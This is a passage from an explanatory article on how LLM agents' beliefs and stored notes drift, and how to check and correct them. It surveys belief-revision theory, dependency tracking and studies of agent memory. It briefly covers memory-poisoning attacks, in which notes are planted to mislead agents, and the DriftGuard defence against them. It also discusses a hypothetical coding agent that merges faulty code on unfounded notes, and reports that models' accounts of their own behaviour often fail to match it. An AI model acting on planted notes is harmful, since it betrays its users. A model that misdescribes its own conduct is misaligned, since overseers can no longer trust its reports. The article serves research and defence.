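M = Σ_i (Δ_i − Δ̄)(b_i − b̄) / Σ_i (b_i − b̄)²

Here is an example with four claims.

| Claim | Earlier belief | Later belief | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.38 | −0.02 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.62 | +0.02 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.86 | +0.06 |

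The average change is zero and the average earlier belief is 0.50, so the numerator is 0.04, the denominator is 0.20, and M is 0.2. For every ten percentage points of extra confidence at the start, a belief moved up by two points more. A reader could have predicted every change from the second column alone. A negative M would mean that high beliefs tended to fall and low ones tended to rise.

He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting events, considering opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite counterarguments, and deciding whether a conference should accept a paper. GPT-4o then read each model's reasoning and assigned a number to the belief expressed at each step. When a model reasoned by itself, 51 of 54 scores were positive. They averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. These scores are for a single step,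 so the effect over a long chain of reasoning could be considerably larger. When two copies of a model debated forecasts, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero.

Setups with Martingale Scores further from zero also tended to produce worse forecasts. He and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25. Models with a Martingale Score near zero did slightly better than that, and models with a Martingale Score of 0.04 did worse, so none of them forecast well. The study did not establish the same link for the paper decisions.

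One result casts doubt on how closely the score tracks entrenchment. Models told to hold on to their first view averaged 0.082 and models told to think critically averaged 0.072, a difference well within the margin of error. All three negative scores for solo reasoning came from models told to hold on to their first view. If the score tracked entrenchment closely, that instruction should have raised it everywhere, but it raised the score only for forecasts.

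### What the score misses

An agent that never changes its mind gets a score of zero, as the martingale property would suggest. The slope also fails to detect a uniform shift. If every belief rises by ten points, the slope stays at zero and the whole change appears in β₀. Compaction could easily cause a similar shift by dropping "may" from one claim after another, so a tester should report β₀ along with the slope.

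A positive score can also come from learning the truth. Suppose a model gives 70% probability to each claim in a set of which 90% are true, and 30% to each claim in a set of which 10% are true. It then looks up every answer, and its average beliefs move to 90% and 10%. The score is 1, the highest in any of these examples, because the model's first estimates were too close to 50%. In He and colleagues' experiments, the first estimate came from the opening of the model's reasoning, where cautious wording is common, so some of the positive scores may have the same cause.

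Measurement noise has the opposite effect. A first reading that is too high by chance tends to be followed by a lower one. If chance accounts for a tenth of the variance in the first readings, the regression slope will be about −0.1 even when the beliefs never change. The remedy is to question two copies at the start, then use one answer to calculate the change and the other as the earlier belief in the regression.

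The score needs no answer key, so it works for opinions and future events but cannot show which beliefs are true. It also describes a set of beliefs rather than any one of them, and He and colleagues used over 100 questions for each score. A developer with several hundred saved sessions could use it to test whether a new compaction method pushes beliefs in a predictable direction, but not to decide whether to stop the coding agent from making a particular merge.

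### Telling drift from noise

A difference between two copies of an agent might be due to chance. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), which is about replacing the model inside an agent, proposes that a difference should count as drift only if it is larger than the variation between repeated runs of the same unchanged agent. *Do AI Personas Grow?* (2026) measured this kind of variation in eight models that played invented characters and filled in a personality questionnaire twice. With nothing in between, the answers moved by an average of 0.025 to 0.080 points, depending on the model. After the character went through a life event and reflected on it, they moved by 0.100 to 0.237 points. The events had an effect in every model, but in the weakest case the movement was only 1.6 times what repeating the questionnaire produced.

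Asking copies the same question many times will not show whether their answers depend on its wording. The tester should therefore word the question in several ways, including asking about the opposite claim. If copies give an 80% probability that the refund test is flaky and a 60% probability that it is sound, the total is 140%, so at least one of those numbers does not measure a belief.

The model itself may also change during a study. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) tracked several chatbots' ratings of US presidents' actions for about a month. For most of them, the typical difference between ratings made on separate days grew by 0.06 to 0.14 points as the interval lengthened from one day to 25. For Mistral's, it grew from 0.67 to about 1.0, mostly because the company changed the system once mid-month. Testers can detect such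 changes by saving the context of a session and questioning a copy of it again later. If the same context then produces a different answer, the model or its software has changed.

The model that judges the answers can drift in the same way. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes having the judge periodically rescore a fixed set of items that people have already scored. Since the items never change, any change in their scores must come from the judge.

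Tests of remedies also need a control. *FinPersona-Bench* (2026) tests whether repeating an agent's instructions at every step prevents drift in a trading simulation, and compares this with inserting neutral text of the same length in the same place. Ding and colleagues ran a similar check on their inserted exchange and found that a version that never mentioned the assistant's identity worked just as well for getting models to follow strict output formats.

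### When answers do not match behaviour

An agent can answer questions about itself the same way every time and still behave differently from what it says. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave 25 models a questionnaire about habits typical of language models, such as refusing too readily. Each model answered all 300 items 30 times, and the answers were highly consistent. Contreras then had 151 people rate 2,500 samples of the models' writing. The average correlation between the questionnaire and the ratings was 0.09, which is indistinguishable from zero. The models described themselves reasonably well only on wordiness, where the correlation was 0.40.

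A second model acting as judge may not catch errors in an agent's description of itself, because the two may share a bias. The models' descriptions of their own responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with ratings by model judges but only at 0.18 with ratings by people.

The mismatch also appears when models work as agents. *AgentHabit* (2026) asked 14 models how they would typically behave in everyday agent tasks, repeating each question ten times with the options shuffled, and compared the answers with records of the tasks. The answers only partly matched the records and did not reliably predict what a model did most often. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) found an average gap of 22.7 percentage points between questionnaire scores and behaviour. Behaviour also varied by 23.4 points depending on whether the model was making its own decision, giving advice or carrying out a task. A check on the coding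 agent's actions should therefore use coding work, since the advice it would give a friend about flaky tests could be quite different from what it would do itself.

Questionnaires sometimes give accurate results. In *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026), models played 75 characters whose personalities people had already rated. The models' questionnaire answers correlated with those ratings slightly more strongly (0.62) than their behaviour did in two kinds of test (0.57 and 0.52). It is easier for a model to report on a character it has been given than on its own habits, perhaps because it can draw on what it knows of the character.

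These studies all concern personality and habits. Factual beliefs may be easier to report. Smolin and Wilder found that the best models' stated probabilities predicted their decisions well, but they tested only single decisions. Geng and colleagues found that answers and actions could shift by different amounts over a long interaction. Answers can also move in the opposite direction from internal measurements. In *Don't Ask* (2026), models' ratings of their own wellbeing, interest and focus rose over ten turns while internal probe scores for the same states fell. Probes have problems of their own, so it is hard to say which measure was right.

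To check the coding agent's actions, evaluators would give another copy a failing refund test and let it choose between reading the log, rerunning the test and merging. They should give a further copy the same choice after it has read strong evidence that the test is reliable. If both copies merge, evaluators can infer little from the merge about what the agent believes about the test.

### A benchmark of the user's beliefs

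Despite its name, *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) measures how well a model tracks a user's beliefs, rather than whether the model's own beliefs drift. It contains 2,400 scripted histories, each with 10 to 50 conversations, in which a user's views on health, politics, values or products change or stay the same. After each conversation, the model estimates the user's current beliefs as a set of numbers between −1 and 1, which the researchers compare with estimates by human annotators. The seven models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are from 2024.

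Its score for resisting drift has a more serious problem. The score applies to conversations that contain no new evidence, where the user's belief should stay put:

score = 1 − average of [(change in the model's estimate) · (change in the user's true belief) / (product of the two sizes + a tiny constant)]

If the user's belief doesn't change, the second change and the fraction are both zero, so the score is 1 whatever the model's output. The score can fall below 1 only if the annotators recorded some change, and it falls furthest for a model that follows the change correctly. A model whose estimate moves in exactly the wrong direction scores nearly 2, although the scale is supposed to end at 1. The published scores lie between 0.57 and 0.81. If the formula is the one the researchers used, those scores don't clearly measure drift. The score is meant to detect whether a model pushes users towards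 a new opinion, but no model could have done so here because the conversations were written in advance.

Myakala and colleagues' main conclusion is that models face a trade-off between following real changes of mind and resisting drift. Even if we accept their scores, the evidence for this is weak. When the models could look up earlier conversations, the scores for following changes and resisting drift had a correlation of about +0.5 across the seven models, but a trade-off should make it negative. GPT-4o fits the trade-off, with the best score for following changes and one of the worst for resisting drift, but the smallest model was worst at both.

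The scores for noticing contradictions are also hard to interpret. GPT-4o scored 0.74 at pointing out conflicts with earlier conversations in a condition where the models saw only the current one. It could have scored that high only if the user mentioned the earlier view again or the graders were lenient.

The evidence sensitivity index is one measure worth keeping. It is the share of conversations with new evidence in which the model's estimate changed noticeably, minus the same share for conversations without new evidence. A model whose estimate changed in 80% of the first group and 17% of the second would score 0.63, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did with access to earlier conversations. The index counts changes in the wrong direction the same as changes in the right one, so it needs a separate check on direction. With that check added, a tester could apply the index to copies of an agent, asking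 for the agent's own beliefs before and after a new log, a repeated remark or the question "Are you sure?"

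## Checking an agent's records against the evidence

Questioning copies of an agent can show what it believes, but not whether its notes justify those beliefs. Checking that requires comparing the notes with the evidence behind them, which is possible only if the notes identify that evidence.

### What a checkable record contains

Besides the claim, source, certainty and date in the labelled fields described earlier, a checkable record needs links to any claims from which the agent inferred it. The coding agent might keep these four notes:

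| Note | Claim | Source | Date | Confidence | Inferred from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The refund test failed, then passed on the same code | Test output | Monday | 95% | |
| 2 | The refund test is flaky | Agent | Monday | 67% | Note 1 |
| 3 | The refund code is correct | Agent | Tuesday | 60% | Note 2 |
| 4 | Gift-card refunds work | Agent; Priya, who tried one | Wednesday | 90% | Note 3, or Priya's trial |

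Reading the last column in reverse shows which claims depend on each note. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) also recommends recording the version of whatever the claim is about and keeping a list of checks the agent still has to do. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) suggests marking links as verified, guessed or unknown, so that nobody mistakes a partial list of reasons for a complete one.

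On Thursday, the agent finds a log showing that Monday's passing run used an old copy of the code. Note 1 is therefore false. Notes 2 and 3 have lost their only support, so the agent should withdraw all three. Note 4 can stay because Priya's trial supports it.

If the agent only deletes note 1, its file will still contain "the refund test is flaky" and "the refund code is correct", so a later session will be as ready to merge the code as before. The mistake will also be harder to trace, because the note that pointed to Monday's runs will be gone. It is safer to keep note 1 and mark it as withdrawn, with the reason. Otherwise a later session might find Monday's test output and infer the same false claim again.

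Because withdrawing a claim is different from denying it, an agent that withdraws its claim that the test is flaky should return to its original 20% confidence, not to zero.

### Belief revision and truth maintenance

Philosophers and computer scientists worked on this problem long before language models existed. The best-known theory is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, which includes everything that follows logically from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes three ways of changing the set:

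- *Expansion*, K + p, adds the sentence p and removes nothing.
- *Contraction*, K ÷ p, removes p, along with enough other beliefs that the rest no longer imply it.
- *Revision*, K ∗ p, adds p and removes enough to keep the set consistent.

Revision combines the other two operations. To accept p, the agent first gives up the opposite belief, ¬p, and then adds p:

K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

Given Thursday's log, the agent should replace note 1 (revision), because it has learned that the opposite is true. It should withdraw notes 2 and 3 (contraction), because it has lost its reasons for them without learning that they are false.

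AGM also requires an agent to give up no more than it has to, which makes the theory a poor guide to the refund notes. "The test is flaky" does not logically imply that the test failed and then passed on Monday. The agent can therefore give up note 1 and keep note 2 without breaking any of AGM's rules, because the rules depend on what sentences imply and not on why the agent came to believe them. (AGM theorists rank beliefs by how reluctant an agent should be to give them up, and call this ranking "entrenchment". In their sense, entrenchment is no fault.)

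Truth maintenance systems, which Jon Doyle introduced in 1979, store the reasons for each belief as well. Each belief has one or more justifications, each a list of premises. The program labels a belief "in" if all the premises of at least one justification are in, and "out" otherwise. When note 1 goes out, notes 2 and 3 go out too, but note 4 stays in because of Priya's trial. Two notes that cite only each other don't count as support for each other. *MemShift* (2026) describes a later version by Johan de Kleer that labels each belief with the sets of assumptions it depends on.

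Stored reasons also avoid a problem with recovery, AGM's most disputed rule. It requires an agent that gives up a belief and then regains it to regain every other belief it lost by giving up the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample in which someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. Later, a reliable source confirms that she had a child. Recovery requires the reader to believe again that she had a son and a daughter, although the novel was the only source for either. A truth maintenance system would accept that she had a child, based on the new source, without restoring the novel's claims.

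*PACMI* (2026) applies truth maintenance to agents' notes. It replaces the labels "in" and "out" with degrees of validity because an agent has to rank the notes it retrieves.

### What links between notes can prevent

*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests how much difference such links make. In its simulated histories, an agent verifies pieces of software and remembers the results. A library might pass because a component it uses passed, which in turn passed because its signing key was valid. Many sessions later, the user mentions that someone has revoked the key, then asks the agent to publish the library. The agent's note that the library passed was true when written, but it depended on the key that has since been revoked.

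With ordinary notes, the agent published 62% of the items that had become unsafe because something they depended on had failed. When it decided from memory and none of the notes it retrieved mentioned the failure, it published 645 of 657 such items (98%). When a retrieved note did mention the failure, it still published 199 of 318 (63%).

The researchers then added a field to each stored verdict that listed what the verdict depended on. Before the agent read its notes, a program checked this field and marked the verdict as unsettled if anything it depended on had failed. The agent then published 0.3% of the unsafe items and needed 37% fewer checks than an agent that verified everything. Marking every old verdict as unsettled after any failure was equally safe but required 32% more checks than marking only the dependent ones.

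The method depends on the agent having the links. When the dependencies and the verdict appeared in different sessions, the agent's notes missed some of the dependencies, and the share of unsafe items it published rose to between 9% and 22%. In those tests, it published 1 of 370 unsafe items whose chain of links was complete and 40 of 81 where a link was missing. An agent running on a smaller model often failed to record links or failures, and it published 30% of unsafe items. The researchers recommend that an agent verify everything if its links are incomplete and even one mistake would be unacceptable.

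Following the dependencies between claims is easier than discovering them. In tests where the true dependencies were known, *Grounded Continuation* (2026) found every affected claim, including those several steps away. But people rarely state dependencies, and *MemShift* notes that a list of what an agent read only approximates what it relied on. For example, an agent may open ten files and rely on one.

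One solution is to have a model guess the links between claims and then test each guess. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe such a test in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*. They ask whether the second claim would still hold if the first were no longer valid and everything else stayed the same. "A review at three on Friday is possible" would no longer hold if "the user is free on Friday afternoon" became invalid, so news of a Friday flight should cancel the review. If the second claim would only become doubtful, their program flags it as uncertain.

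This program beat a rival by 6.9 points when the affected claim was one step from the change, and by 26.0 points when it was at least three steps away, on a score that penalises both missed and needless withdrawals. The result is preliminary because the researchers wrote all 50 test cases themselves. *TRACE* (2026), which uses a similar guess-and-verify procedure, acknowledges that a model's judgment can miss hidden dependencies.

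### Progression of States

Links show which claims to reconsider once the agent knows that something has changed. Progression of States (Luo et al., October 2026) also looks for errors that nobody has reported. The agent keeps a written estimate of the things in the current world, their states and the relations between them. Each state and relation has a source and a confidence, and supporting evidence where available. This is a rough substitute for the belief state described earlier, because the confidences are separate numbers that need not add up to one.

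The record also lists two kinds of *gap*. An epistemic gap is something the agent still has to find out, such as whether the refund code has a bug. An achievement gap is something it still has to do, such as merging the repair. The agent works on one gap at a time and chooses its actions based on the record instead of the full history.

After each action, the agent drafts an update to the record. A second component, the Belief Sentinel, looks for contradictions within the draft and for conflicts with the latest observation or earlier evidence. It reports any problems to the agent, which revises the draft before saving it.

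The system also watches for *belief trapping*, in which the agent keeps acting but makes no meaningful progress. It examines the last eight updates and calculates a health score:

H = 1 − max over gap types of [P × max(S, R)]

- P, gap persistence, is the share of gaps of one type that were open at the start of the period and stayed open throughout.
- S, stagnation, is the share of updates that made no recorded progress.
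- R, recurrence, measures how often the part of the record relevant to the current gap returns to an earlier state.

Suppose every epistemic gap has stayed open, so P = 1, while S = 0.8 and R = 0.5. H uses the larger of S and R, so H = 1 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.2, provided the achievement gaps don't give a larger product. The system diagnoses trapping when H is 0.25 or below, so it would diagnose this agent as trapped. If the same gaps had stayed open while the agent made progress at every step and never returned to an earlier state, S and R would both be 0 and H would be 1, so the system would not diagnose trapping just because a job is long.

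When the score falls too low, the system tells the agent what to avoid and what kind of progress it needs. In one case, an agent investigating a slow inventory service could not tell whether the cause was the database or the service's own processing, and it kept searching logs that could not settle the question. The system told it to stop repeating itself and find evidence that would distinguish the two explanations. After three more unproductive steps, the agent checked processor activity and later submitted the correct diagnosis.

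The score would probably miss the coding agent's loop of reruns. That agent treats the flakiness question as settled, so its record contains no open gap about it and P for that gap never rises. In diagnostic tasks, the system also counts any large enough change in confidence as progress, even if the agent has moved away from the truth.

### Gains and costs

Luo and colleagues tested the system on simulated household chores, office and data tasks, faults in software services, and medical diagnosis. The table gives the percentage of cases solved with Qwen3.7-Plus. The second row shows the best result from four other ways of managing an agent's context.

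| Method | Chores | Office tasks | Software faults | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 62.7 | 43.6 | 24.3 | 38.9 |
| Best alternative | 72.4 | 52.6 | 28.2 | 41.9 |
| Progression of States | 88.8 | 56.4 | 38.8 | 45.0 |
| Without the consistency check | 73.9 | 44.6 | 31.1 | 44.5 |
| Without trapping detection and recovery | 73.1 | 48.2 | 34.0 | 42.4 |

The system also came first on all four benchmarks with two other models, though sometimes narrowly. With GLM-5.3, it led by 2 tasks out of 134 on the chores.

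The last two rows suggest that writing beliefs down is not enough. On the office tasks, the version without a consistency check did barely better than an agent reading its full history, and with the other two models it did slightly worse. An unchecked record can apparently hurt performance about as much as it helps. Trapping detection mattered more for diagnosis, where removing it lowered scores by 2.7 to 4.0 points and removing the consistency check lowered them by less than one.

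These scores measure finished tasks, so they don't show how many false claims the Sentinel caught. On the software faults, it also used about five times as many tokens as the agent with the full history. Every method had the same limit on actions but not on computation, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

### When the checker makes the same mistake

In these tests, the Sentinel ran on the same model as the agent. Suppose an agent writes 10 false claims in 100 updates, and a checker catches 80% of false claims. If the checker's errors are independent of the agent's, 2 false claims remain. But if 5 of the 10 come from a misunderstanding that the checker shares, it misses those 5 and 1 of the other 5, so 6 remain.

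The medical cases probably show this effect. In many of the wrong diagnoses, the agent had received the right information but lacked the medical knowledge to interpret it. A checker with the same gap would miss the error, which fits the small benefit of the consistency check in those cases. Luo and colleagues accept that a record can be consistent and still wrong. The office shop's AI manager and the reviewer in the Pokémon run had much the same problem.

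A checker running on a different model would help to the extent that its mistakes differ from the agent's. But like the fresh copy that receives only the agent's evidence, it could not find a conflict with a log the agent never opened. To find one, the checker would have to open the log itself or rerun the test on a clean copy of the code.

### Finding the note behind an action

Sometimes a person notices a strange action first and wants to know which note caused it. The wording of the notes is a poor guide, because the most suspicious one may have had no effect. The island experiment found the cause for one agent by erasing a false claim and running the task again. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automates a similar comparison. It is mainly meant to catch notes planted to mislead an agent, and all the tests used such notes.

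The method first builds a set of training examples:

1. Save the agent's state just before an action, including the notes it has retrieved.
2. Have a model rewrite one note to remove anything that looks harmful, and leave the other notes alone.
3. Run the rest of the task from that point with the original note and again with the rewritten one.
4. Record whether the rewrite changed the next action, stopped an attack, prevented a broken rule or rescued a failed task.

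Because the two runs start from the same state and use the same random seed, the researchers can attribute a difference between them to the note. They repeat the comparison three times and take a majority vote on each of the four outcomes.

Replaying a task for every note would be too slow while an agent is working, so Pan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to predict the four outcomes from what is known before the action. The system takes the largest of the four predicted probabilities as the note's risk and rewrites the note if that risk exceeds a threshold.

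This adds an average of 1.5 seconds and about 1,000 tokens to a task, whereas replaying would take roughly 20 times as long. Across nine combinations of benchmark and attack, the attack success rate fell from 20–77% to 3–6%, and the agents completed more of their tasks in every case.

False alarms are a bigger problem than these results suggest. In one test, the threshold was set so that the detector wrongly flagged 10% of harmless notes. The table shows the implied results per 1,000 notes retrieved by an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna, calculated from the published detection rates and the share of harmful notes in each benchmark.

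| Benchmark | Harmful notes | Caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical records (MINJA) | 64 | 43 | 94 | 31% |
| Driving (AgentPoison) | 106 | 77 | 89 | 46% |
| Several kinds of agent (MPBench) | 41 | 23 | 96 | 19% |

Harmful notes should be much rarer in ordinary use. If 1 note in 1,000 were harmful, there would be over 100 false alarms for each correct one. Each false alarm triggers an unnecessary rewrite, which may do little damage to a single note. But when the researchers set the threshold close to zero, so that the system rewrote nearly every note, the agents' success at their tasks collapsed.

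The method is also less suited to honest mistakes because the model that rewrites notes is instructed to preserve harmless facts, and "the refund test is flaky" looks like one. Deleting the note and replaying the task would show whether it affected the agent's actions, but not whether it was false, since deleting a true note can change those actions too.

Testing one note at a time can also miss a cause. If the notes file and a summary both contain the flakiness claim, removing either one leaves the other, and the agent still merges the code. Each copy would appear to have no effect, much as removing a single message did little in the scheduling experiment. Pan and colleagues list interactions between notes as a limitation.

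### What each check would catch

The methods detect different errors. The table applies them to the refund test, where "replay" means comparing runs with and without one note.

| Error in the notes | Consistency check | Links between claims | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction: the test is both flaky and reliable | Likely | Not by themselves | Only if one note changes the action |
| Unsupported claim: "flaky" with no evidence | Likely, if it demands evidence | Yes, because the claim has no source | Only if the note changes the action |
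| Stale claim: a colleague has since repaired the test | Only if it sees news of the repair | Yes, if the notes record the repair and link it to the claim | Only if the note changes the action |
| Several false notes that agree | Unlikely | Unlikely, if each note cites another source or note | Unlikely, if the other notes are enough to cause the action |

The coding agent could easily write false notes that agree with each other. It might record that the test is flaky, that eight reruns passed and that the refund code is correct. Each claim would have a source, and none of the three methods would detect that the passes, as explained earlier, are not evidence of flakiness.

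To find such an error, the agent or a reviewer has to collect evidence that could contradict the notes. Doing this for every note would remove much of the benefit of keeping them. It makes more sense to do it before an action that is hard to undo, such as a merge, and only for the few claims that action depends on. The links show which claims those are.

### Correction and deletion get less attention

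*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving information and 200 with writing it. Fewer dealt with updating it (127), auditing how an agent had used it (88) or forgetting it (66). Only 27 covered rollback, which means undoing what an agent did because of a bad record, and none reported how often recovery worked or what resources it required.

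The survey does not cover all the relevant work, and its categories overlap. But the researchers searched specifically for work on correction and deletion, so the survey should, if anything, overstate how common such work is. The share of works that covered forgetting, auditing or rollback rose from 12% for 2023 to 46% for 2026.

Deletion often fails as it did with note 1, because many systems remove an entry from the index that the agent searches but leave the same claim in an earlier summary. To correct a mistake, it helps to keep the old claim and mark it as withdrawn, but if a user wants private information erased, the system has to remove the original, everything derived from it and any temporary copies. Links between notes would help with both tasks.

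Rollback is hardest when the agent's actions have had effects outside its own files. *Always-On Agents* found even less work on reversing such effects than on restoring an agent's records. If the coding agent merges the faulty code and the shop pays customers the wrong refunds, withdrawing notes 1, 2 and 3 will not correct those payments.
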